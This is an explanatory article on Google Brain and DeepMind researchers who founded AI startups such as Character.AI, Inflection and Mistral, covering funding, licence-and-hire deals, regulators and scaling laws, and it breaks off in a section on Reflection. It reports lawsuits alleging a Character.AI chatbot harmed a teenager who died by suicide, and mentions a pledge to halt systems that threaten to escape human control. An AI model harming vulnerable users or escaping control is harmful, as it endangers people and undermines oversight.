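# Google DeepMind and Google Brain alumni who founded AI startups after 2020

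## Google's two AI labs and the researchers who left them

Google Brain and DeepMind were Google's two artificial intelligence laboratories. Brain was an in-house research team based in California, and DeepMind was a London company that Google bought in 2014. Google merged them into Google DeepMind in April 2023. Since 2021, many of their best-known researchers have left to start companies, including Character.AI, Inflection AI, Mistral, Sakana AI and Ineffable Intelligence. Some founders wanted the public to have chatbots and assistants that Google was slow to release. Others wanted to build models that anyone could download, or to pursue research on their own terms.

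Most of the companies build foundation models. These large models are trained on broad data, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. The most familiar kind are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download and run its parameters (the numbers set during training), whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code.

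Training such models is expensive, so the founders needed investors early. A company's first substantial sale of shares to investors is its seed round. Its post-money valuation is the value a funding round puts on it, including the money just raised. For example, if investors pay $1 billion for a fifth of a company, its post-money valuation is $5 billion. Some founders later joined a large company through a licence-and-hire deal, in which the large company hires a startup's founders and staff and pays to license its technology without buying the startup.

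### Google Brain and DeepMind before the merger

Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng started Google Brain in 2011 to try out deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, with Google's computers and data. Brain's researchers published widely and wrote tools that much of the field adopted, such as TensorFlow, a framework for building and training neural networks. Their work on language and translation had obvious uses in Google's products.

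Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks. Many of DeepMind's best-known systems relied on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which actions that earn a reward become more likely. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against itself. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

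People inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group working on ideas that might have no direct application in Google products, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023). Until 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, likewise reported DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the ventures with less immediate effect on the business.

DeepMind's founders had also tried to leave Google by making the lab independent again. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards the effort, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree, as Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby recounts in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). Google kept the lab, but the partnership between Hoffman and Suleyman that began with this attempt later led them to found Inflection.

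### The merger of April 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It used a network design that Google researchers had invented, but Google had no comparable product on the market. Five months later, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced that Brain and DeepMind would merge under Hassabis.

Pichai and Hassabis told staff that the merger was for speed and scale. In their joint announcement, *Google DeepMind*, Pichai wrote that one team backed by Google's computing resources would make faster progress. In his own memo, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) called for "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and for simpler decision-making. Both also said that the merger would help Google build AI safely. Neither mentioned ChatGPT, but Alba and Love did, and they described the merger as Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

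Alba and Love's account also differs from Pichai's on what happened to Dean, who had led Google's AI research. Pichai called Dean's new post of chief scientist an "elevated role". Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Both descriptions can be true, but the second makes it clearer that Brain's researchers, who were used to publishing freely and following their own interests, would now answer to DeepMind's chief executive and work to a plan for shared products.

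A year later, in *Building for our AI future*, Pichai credited the merger with helping to speed up the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Google's management was judging its own decision, though Gemini did later narrow the gap with ChatGPT.

### The transformer and its eight authors

Google invented the transformer, the design that OpenAI turned into a product. A transformer breaks text into small pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. At every layer, a step called attention updates each token's numbers with information from the other tokens, giving more weight to the most relevant ones, so "bank" gets different numbers near "river" than near "loan". Earlier language networks mostly read one word at a time, but a transformer processes a whole passage at once in training, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text.

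Eight authors described the transformer in "Attention Is All You Need", a paper of 2017. All eight have since left Google, and seven have founded companies. Seven of them appeared on stage together in March 2024, and VentureBeat's *Attention is All You Need creators look beyond Transformers at Nvidia GTC* lists where each of the eight worked at the time. With the later moves of Shazeer and Vaswani added, their paths are as follows:

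- Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI in 2021 and returned to Google in 2024 to help lead Gemini. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving again, this time for OpenAI, as reported by Dey and Cai (2026), in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*.
- Ashish Vaswani co-founded Adept AI and then Essential AI, and moved to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2026.
- Niki Parmar co-founded Adept AI and Essential AI with Vaswani.
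- Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo.
- Jakob Uszkoreit co-founded Inceptive, which uses AI to design medicines based on RNA.
- Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI as a researcher and is the only one of the eight who did not found a company.
- Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses (earlier: 2019).
- Illia Polosukhin co-founded NEAR, now a blockchain company (earlier: 2017).

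The paper's title page lists Parmar, Uszkoreit and Jones under Google Research, the larger division that contained Brain, though VentureBeat loosely calls the eight a Google Brain team.

### Rules on releasing, publishing and leaving

Before ChatGPT, researchers who wanted to build products commonly complained that Google would not release their products. Shazeer left in 2021 after the company decided against pushing a chatbot he had championed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. Dean defended Google's caution at a staff meeting in December 2022, CNBC reported, saying that a chatbot's mistakes would hurt Google's reputation far more than a small startup's, so Google had to move more conservatively. Hassabis made a broader case for caution, telling *Time* that AI could become powerful enough to do grave damage and that not everybody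 in the field was thinking about this.

Google became less cautious in 2023. That January, the *New York Times* reported on an internal presentation in which Google proposed to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. By April, workers were telling Bloomberg that Google was compromising on misinformation and other harms in its hurry to catch up (Alba and Love). Frustration with slow releases is therefore a plausible motive for people who left in 2021 or 2022, but a less plausible one for those who left later.

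Academic researchers had joined both labs partly because they could continue publishing there. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2023 that Dean had told staff that February to share papers only after Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* described tighter rules at Google DeepMind, citing seven current and former scientists. They complained of stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

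Some of the withheld work had little to do with trade secrets. Researchers told the *Financial Times* that the lab had held back findings that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Google DeepMind replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. These details all come from one newspaper's interviews with mostly anonymous sources, so it is hard to know how often the lab blocked a paper. The six-month delay is a specific rule, though, and six months is a long time in this field for a researcher whose reputation depends on being first.

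Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's UK staff had contracts that barred them from working for a competitor for up to a year after they left, in some cases on full pay. Such non-compete clauses can also stop people from setting up a competing business. Google said that it used them selectively, to protect its legitimate interests. The British government has estimated that about five million employees in Britain have a non-compete clause, typically lasting about six months. In 2023 the Conservative government announced a limit of three months, but it did not bring this in before the 2024 general election, according to Slaughter and May's *Labour markets in the spotlight*. California, where Google is based, voids nearly all such clauses, so a researcher there could resign and start a rival company immediately.

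### The founders

The table below lists the best-known companies that researchers from the two labs have founded since 2020.

| Company | Founders from Google's labs | Lab left | Year of leaving | Co-founders from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas | Google Brain | 2021 | None |
| Essential AI | Ashish Vaswani, Niki Parmar | Google Brain | 2021 | None |
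| Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan | DeepMind | 2019 (Suleyman, who stayed at Google until 2022); 2022 (Simonyan) | Reid Hoffman (investor) |
| Ideogram | Mohammad Norouzi, William Chan, Chitwan Saharia, Jonathan Ho | Google Brain | 2022 | None |
| Reka | Dani Yogatama, Yi Tay and others | DeepMind (Yogatama); Google Brain (Tay) | 2022 (Yogatama); 2023 (Tay) | Mikel Artetxe (Meta) and others |
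| Mistral | Arthur Mensch | DeepMind | 2023 | Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix (both Meta) |
| Sakana AI | David Ha, Llion Jones | Google Brain (Ha); Google Research (Jones) | 2022 (Ha); 2023 (Jones) | Ren Ito (Stability AI) |
| H | Laurent Sifre, Karl Tuyls, Daan Wierstra, Julien Perolat | Google DeepMind | 2024 | Charles Kantor (Stanford University) |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | Google DeepMind | 2024 | None |
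| Recursive Superintelligence | Tim Rocktäschel | Google DeepMind | By April 2026 | Richard Socher (formerly Salesforce) and others |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Google DeepMind | 2026 | None at the start |
| Isomorphic Labs | Demis Hassabis | Did not leave | – | None |

The label "Google alumni startup" fits several of these companies poorly. It fits Isomorphic Labs, which applies AI to drug discovery, worst, because Hassabis set it up inside Alphabet and continued to run DeepMind. More of Mistral's founders came from Meta than from Google. Other founders did not go straight from the lab to these companies. Suleyman moved from DeepMind to a policy job at Google in 2019, two years before he left to start Inflection. Vaswani and Parmar founded Adept before Essential AI, and Ha worked at Stability AI, a maker of image-generating models, before Sakana.

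The label affects funding totals. In *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*, Chandler (2026) puts the total funding of DeepMind's European offshoots at well over $5 billion. That includes more than $600 million for Isomorphic, which never left Alphabet, and $3.1 billion for Mistral.

### How many alumni have started companies?

Chandler's article draws on a count by Evertrace, which sells data on founders to venture capital investors. Tech.eu's *DeepMind alumni start dozens of European startups in last 18 months* reports that in May 2026 Evertrace identified 112 DeepMind alumni who had launched a startup, or seemed to be launching one, in the previous 18 months. Of these, 70 were in the United States and 28 in the United Kingdom.

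Only 38 of the 112 had started a company. The other 74 had moved into a "stealth" role, which usually means that someone is working on an unannounced startup but can also mean very little, and Tech.eu did not fully confirm that each role represented a new company. Tech.eu also used "alumni" loosely. Its examples include three former interns, a former consultant and a founder who had received a DeepMind scholarship. Chandler calls this founder a former DeepMind researcher. The news site Sifted left former interns out of its list of DeepMind founders in Europe.

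The two articles also disagree on the period in which the 112 people were counted. Tech.eu gives 18 months, while Chandler counts from the second quarter of 2025, which is about a year. That changes the rate from roughly six new founders a month to nine. Chandler also writes that alumni founded 37 startups in the UK and Europe, but 37 is the number of people Evertrace placed there, including those in stealth roles. If it were the number of companies, the United States could have had only one.

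The American lead is probably due partly to the merger. Google DeepMind has included Brain's largely American staff since 2023, so "DeepMind alumni" now covers many people who would once have been counted as Brain alumni.

Evertrace's co-founder Jacob Houlberg told Chandler that very few companies of DeepMind's size had produced so many influential AI startups. He may be right, but checking this would require knowing how many people left DeepMind over the same period, and a similar count for OpenAI or Meta. In 2023 Business Insider found nearly 200 former DeepMind employees at startups, as reported in *DeepMind’s Offspring Proliferate*, but this included people who had joined a startup without founding it. The figure of 38 is a better count of existing companies, though former interns founded some of them.

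## Character.AI and Inflection: founders hired by large companies

Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and Mustafa Suleyman all worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google did not release to the public. They left within a few months of each other and started two companies to build chatbots. In 2024 Google and Microsoft hired them through deals that also licensed their companies' technology.

### Meena and LaMDA

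De Freitas told the Brazilian newspaper O Popular that he wrote his first chatbot at nine and gave it up because the technology of the late 1990s was too limited to develop it further. He joined Google in 2016 to work on machine learning at YouTube and began another chatbot, Meena, as a side project.

He published the results under another of his surnames, Adiwardana. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) described Meena, a network with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. Human judges marked whether each reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would fit dozens of other remarks. On the average of the two scores, Meena got 79%, compared with 86% for people and 56% for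 two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot. Versions of Meena that were better at predicting the next word also scored higher with the judges, which suggested that a larger model would hold better conversations.

Shazeer joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). The largest version had 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). LaMDA drafted several replies, discarded those a filter marked as unsafe, looked up facts with tools such as a search system, and chose the best reply that remained.

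### Why Google did not release the chatbot

De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, then to build it into Google Assistant, and later to offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly turned them down, according to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by Fox Business. Pichai personally asked the pair to stay but did not promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021.

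Shazeer later explained to a16z, a venture capital firm that had invested in his startup, that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". Google cited safety and quality. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, told the *Journal* that Google's leaders had rejected even a limited release of Meena because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people could safely use every day.

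The LaMDA paper, whose authors include Shazeer and De Freitas, gives Google's reasons some support. Making the model larger improved its conversation much more than its safety or its "groundedness", meaning how often reliable sources supported its factual claims. Further training on examples that people had rated improved both, but LaMDA still did worse than humans on them.

However, these results do not explain why Google refused access to outside researchers, who could have helped find the faults. OpenAI had given researchers a version of GPT-2 while holding back the full public release. Current and former employees also told the *Journal* that Google's executives feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising. The two explanations overlap, since unsafe or false answers were a large part of the risk to Google's reputation.

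Shazeer mainly disagreed with Google about what standard a chatbot should meet. He told a16z that a chatbot doctor would have to be very careful about false information, but said of a chatbot friend, "It's just entertainment, it makes things up. That's a feature." This was a reasonable answer to the problem of factual errors, but it did not address the harm an AI friend could do to a vulnerable user.

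Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. It was based partly on LaMDA.

### Character.AI

Shazeer and De Freitas incorporated Character.AI in November 2021 and opened it to the public in 2022. Users could create chatbots with the personality of a historical figure, a fictional character or a stock type such as a psychologist, and could also talk to chatbots made by other users.

Shazeer wanted Character.AI to be more than an entertainment company. He believed that language models would keep improving as developers spent more on them, but that nobody would spend billions without first seeing a very valuable use. He thought conversation could be that use. He also wanted the company to train its own models so that its researchers could adjust every part of the system.

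In March 2023 a16z led a $150 million investment that valued Character.AI at $1 billion, although the company had no revenue, according to Goldman (2024), in *Google’s hiring of Character.AI’s founders is the latest sign*. That September the company was reportedly discussing another round at a valuation of more than $5 billion, but the round never happened.

### Suleyman and Inflection

Suleyman had led DeepMind's work applying AI to areas such as health care. He went on leave in 2019, before moving to Google. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that DeepMind had taken away most of his management duties after complaints that he bullied staff. Suleyman apologised and accepted that he had driven people too hard.

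At Google, Suleyman worked on AI policy and on LaMDA. In a 2025 podcast interview he called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT" and said he left because he was frustrated that Google would not launch it. He said some colleagues thought it was unsafe or too unreliable, and some worried that it would damage the search business. This closely matches Shazeer's account, though both men were describing a former employer after ChatGPT had made their own judgement look good. When Suleyman started Inflection in 2022, he gave CNBC a more positive reason, saying that computers would soon be able to use language about as well as people, which would make new kinds of product possible.

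Inflection, which he founded with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, released a chatbot called Pi in May 2023. Pi was meant to be a kind and supportive companion, and it asked users many questions. The company raised $225 million in 2022 and $1.3 billion in June 2023, when investors including Microsoft and Nvidia valued it at $4 billion.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Microsoft made its deal with Inflection in March 2024. Amazon made a similar one with Adept that June, and Google followed with Character.AI in August. These deals have four main parts:

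1. The large company hires the founders and the staff it wants, usually the researchers who train the models.
2. It pays the startup for a licence to use its technology. The licence is non-exclusive, so the startup still owns the technology and can license it to others.
3. The startup uses much of the money to pay its investors and other shareholders. Without this payment, they would own part of a company that had just lost its most valuable people.
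4. The startup continues as a separate company with its product, its users and its remaining staff, but often without the people who could build its next model.

The reported terms of the two deals were very different.

| | Inflection and Microsoft | Character.AI and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2024 | August 2024 |
| Raised before the deal | About $1.5 billion | $193 million |
| Last valuation | $4 billion | $1 billion |
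| Reported payment | $650 million | $2.7 billion |
| Staff hired | Most of about 70 | Both founders and about 30 others, from a staff of about 130 |
| Reported return | 1.1 to 1.5 times the money invested | About 2.5 times the last share price |

Character.AI's shareholders were to receive $88 a share, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. If that was 2.5 times the last price, the last price was $35.20. At a valuation of $1 billion, that implies about 28.4 million shares, which would cost $2.5 billion at $88 each. This is close to the reported $2.7 billion. Rounding, shares issued after the last funding round, or money that stayed in the company could explain the gap. Google bought no shares, but it seems to have paid roughly what all of them would have cost.

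The investors who put in $150 million in 2023 would have received about $375 million. Earlier investors had contributed only $43 million, so a large part of the $2.7 billion probably went to the founders and employees, who owned shares.

Inflection's figures are harder to reconcile. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring. The Information reported that investors in the first round would get back 1.5 times their money and later investors 1.1 times. Repaying everything Inflection had raised at these rates would cost about $1.77 billion ($338 million for the first round and $1.43 billion for the second), far more than Microsoft paid. Inflection presumably had unspent cash to contribute. Forbes had reported that part of the $1.3 billion second round was credit for cloud computing, which Inflection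 may not have had to repay in cash.

### What regulators did

Merger law mostly applies when one company buys another's shares or assets, or takes control of it. In the United States, companies planning a large acquisition must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. Hiring people does not trigger this rule, and a non-exclusive licence generally does not either. A large company can therefore take over most of what makes a startup a competitor before any regulator examines the deal. The companies defend these deals by saying that the startup remains independent and that employees are free to change jobs.

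In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger. Microsoft had acquired part of Inflection's business by hiring almost the whole team and licensing the technology that the team used. The CMA cleared the deal because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had few British users and had struggled to keep them.

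The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but lost its chance to review it when seven member states withdrew their requests. They did so after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer mergers to the Commission if they had no power to examine them themselves. That November, Germany's competition authority also concluded that the deal was a merger, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for German merger law to apply.

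The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to avoid a review. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had done the same with its Character.AI deal. The inquiry was at an early stage, and the department had not accused Google of wrongdoing. Google replied that it had no ownership stake in Character.AI, which remained a separate company.

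### The lawsuits over harm to teenagers

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, Google, Shazeer and De Freitas in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long and intimate conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia argued that the company had designed a dangerous product and failed to protect children. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, she also argued for strict liability, which lets a court hold a company responsible without proof of negligence or ill intent. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas brought similar cases.

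The claims against Google relied on the history of LaMDA. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, the families' lawyers argued that Shazeer and De Freitas had developed the underlying technology at Google and left when Google refused to release it. Google's refusal could therefore count against it as a sign that it knew of the risks. Shazeer had also told a16z that he wanted to move fast now, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems".

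Google replied that the two companies were separate and that it had never designed or managed Character.AI's models. Shazeer and De Freitas argued that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them personally. Character.AI argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept the free speech argument at that early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims against Google.

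In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and the others. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case. No court had decided whether the chatbot caused the death, or whether a company that licenses a startup's technology and hires its founders shares responsibility for the startup's product.

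Character.AI had announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats. The families' lawyers questioned how the company would enforce the ban and worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had come to depend on the chatbots.

### What became of the two startups

After the Google deal, Character.AI stopped training its own foundation models and adapted open-weight ones, such as Meta's Llama. This saved money, but computing still cost more than the company earned. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which took the figures from 404 Media's report on a court declaration. By August 2026, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

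On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. Google's $2.7 billion had made its shareholders rich but had not given the remaining business a lasting source of income.

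Disney made the opening bid of $20 million. According to Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the offer covers the sale or licence of only some of the company's assets, with an auction set for December 1 and a court hearing for December 3 and 4. A month before the bankruptcy, Disney had hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first corporate chief technology officer. *Disney names Character.AI's chief executive as its first CTO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that less than a year earlier, it had demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters. Disney's approach resembles a much smaller licence-and-hire deal, except that other bidders could compete and a court had to approve the sale.

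Inflection appointed Sean White as its new chief executive and turned to selling AI systems to businesses. In October 2024 it launched a product for businesses with the chipmaker Intel. It kept Pi available to the public.

### What became of the founders

The 2024 deal required Shazeer to return to Google, according to Quartz, but he stayed less than two years. His job at OpenAI is to lead research on model architecture, the basic design of the networks, according to eWeek. After he left, Google still had its licence and any of the other researchers who had stayed. De Freitas was a research scientist at Google DeepMind in January 2026, according to Nolan.

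Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, where he first ran consumer products such as the Copilot assistant. A new contract with OpenAI in October 2025 allowed Microsoft to pursue superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) on its own, and Suleyman set up a team to do so. By June 2026 Microsoft had seven new models, and Suleyman wanted the company to become one of the world's top four AI labs, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*.

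Suleyman says that superintelligence must remain under human control. In a November 2025 essay he proposed a "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems built for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis, with limited autonomy. In December he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that threatened to escape human control. This promise could be hard to keep if rivals did not stop too, since Suleyman also expects superintelligence to be the most valuable technology ever and does not want Microsoft to depend on another company for it.

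Suleyman has also argued against building AI that seems conscious. In an August 2025 essay, he wrote that there was no evidence that existing systems were conscious, but that developers could soon build systems that showed all the outward signs of consciousness. He expected people to grow attached to these systems and campaign for their rights, so he wanted companies to avoid designs that encourage the illusion. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future, and that companies should start checking for signs of it. Both sides accept that a chatbot's claim to have feelings is weak evidence, because it learned to talk from human writing, but they disagree about whether the remaining uncertainty is large enough for companies to act on.

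## Mistral, Reflection, Reka and Essential AI: building models others can download

Mistral, Reflection, Reka and Essential AI all build open-weight models, the kind Character.AI turned to after its founders left. Mistral has done so from the start, while the other three first sold something else.

### Mensch's departure from DeepMind

Arthur Mensch worked on language models at DeepMind for two and a half years, according to the 2024 McKinsey interview *Creating a European AI unicorn*. He had known his co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix of Meta, since they were students. Mensch told the investor Elad Gil in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI* that the three had long thought about starting a company, and that the success of ChatGPT convinced them the time had come. They founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023.

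Mensch saw a chance to hire a good team quickly and follow a path that OpenAI had shown to be possible. He also wanted to find out whether a company could pay for a research lab by selling AI. Most such labs relied on the profits of a large cloud company, and he called Mistral an experiment in doing without one. Unlike Shazeer and Suleyman, he did not blame Google for holding back his work.

Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, when it was a few weeks old. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, that September, after about four months of work. In that time the team collected the data, wrote the training code and went from no GPUs (the chips that do the calculations) to using about 500. Mensch credited working in squads of about five people and taking "not a lot of holidays".

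The team chose a model with about 7 billion parameters because developers were already building on Meta's Llama 7B, which was cheap to run but, in Mensch's view, not good enough. Mistral reported that its model beat Llama 2 13B, which was almost twice the size, on every test it tried. The company released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

### The Chinchilla result

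Mensch had already studied how large a model should be for a given amount of compute. He co-wrote *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper known as the Chinchilla paper. Laurent Sifre, who later co-founded H, was also a co-author.

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models to find the combination that best predicted the next token. They estimated the cost of training with a simple formula:

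**C ≈ 6 × N × D**

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

The team found that N and D should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Replacing D with 20N gives C ≈ 120N², so a developer with four times the compute should double both the model's size and the amount of training text.

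DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. The team used a similar amount of computing to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, the rule gives:

- 20 × 7 billion = 140 billion tokens
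- 6 × 7 billion × 140 billion ≈ 5.9 × 10²¹ operations

This makes the best use of a training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 14 billion parameters costs twice as much per token to run as one with 7 billion.

A developer can therefore save money by training the smaller model for longer. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) fitted a new formula to DeepMind's data. By that formula, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 700 billion tokens to predict text as well as a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the recommended 280 billion.

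| | 14 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 280 billion | About 700 billion |
| Operations to train | 2.4 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²² |
| Operations per token when running | 28 billion | 14 billion |

The smaller model costs about 25% more to train but half as much to run. It makes up the difference after processing a little over 400 billion tokens, which a busy service can do within days. It also fits on cheaper hardware. Meta had trained Llama 7B on 1 trillion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla amount. Mistral did not publish how many tokens it trained its own model on.

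When a company gives away a model's weights, most of this saving goes to the people who run it. The company pays for the extra training and gets a model that more developers want to use.

### How Mistral earns money from free weights

Mensch told Gil that Mistral would give away strong models and sell stronger ones. Its first flagship, Mistral Large, came out in February 2024 only as a paid service. Microsoft also offered it through its Azure cloud, which brought Mistral about 1,000 customers almost immediately. Large companies find it easier to buy software through a cloud they already use.

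Other customers, such as banks, may not want to send their data to another company's servers. Mistral licenses the weights of its paid models to these customers, who can run them on their own machines and modify them. It also sells tools for training customised models.

Mistral's newest flagship, Mistral Large 4, is free to download, but few customers can run it themselves. It is a mixture of experts with about 1 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 52 billion for each token. This design makes a very large model cheaper to run, but all the parameters must still fit in memory. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips, according to Cornelißen's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Most customers will therefore pay someone else to run it. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens the model reads and $2.10 per million it writes.

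The licence protects this income by requiring companies that sell access to models as a service to get a separate licence from Mistral. Any other company can use the model internally or build it into a product for free. Mistral trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, where it also runs the model for customers.

Mistral's main selling point is control. Mensch warns businesses that closed providers keep their customers' data and compete with those customers, though Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, points out that this advice leads customers to Mistral. A stronger argument for control came in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, as eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026) recounts. A company running downloaded weights on its own computers would not have lost access.

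In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double its previous valuation, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the round, and Luxembourg joined as a new investor. The French government holds an indirect stake. Mistral plans to spend the money on research, computing and expansion abroad. Mensch said in November that Mistral was preparing to list its shares, probably in Europe, but not in 2026.

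### Criticism of Mistral's change of course

Some critics say Mistral has become less open. Some European politicians were angry that it released Mistral Large as a paid product and partnered with Microsoft, because it had recently lobbied for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act while presenting itself as a European champion of open models. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, suggested that this image had been a front for American technology companies.

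Mensch replied that Mistral had never promised to give everything away, and needed paid products to support its free ones. Mistral's release of the Large 4 weights in October 2026 supports him, since Large 4 was its most capable model. However, the previous model in the series had the less restrictive Apache 2.0 licence, as Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted before the release. The new licence is also stricter for small hosting companies than the one for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot requires a separate agreement only from hosts whose corporate group has more than $20 million in revenue, while Mistral requires one from every host, including the European cloud companies that might have helped the model spread.

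Other critics say Mistral has given up competing with OpenAI. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, on the French site Developpez.com, argues that Mistral lost ground because it lacked computing power and money, and became a supplier of European "digital sovereignty". Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* also says Mistral has clearly been left behind, but suggests it may have found a better market.

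Mensch rejects this. He told CNBC in September that the American lead was "not extremely large" (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026), and in October he said that Mistral would catch up within months (Journal du Net, *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA*, 2026). Large 4's score makes this hard to believe. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 26 on a general index of ability, compared with 59 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 for the best Chinese open models.

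### Reflection's turn to open weights

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou worked together on Gemini at Google DeepMind. Laskin led work on reward models, which score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. Antonoglou had helped build AlphaGo and its successors. In a 2024 interview with the investment firm Sequoia, Laskin contrasted AlphaGo, which was superhuman at one game, with chatbots, which could do many things but none of them as well. The two left and founded Reflection in March 2024 to build agents that would combine AlphaGo's skill with the breadth of chatbots.

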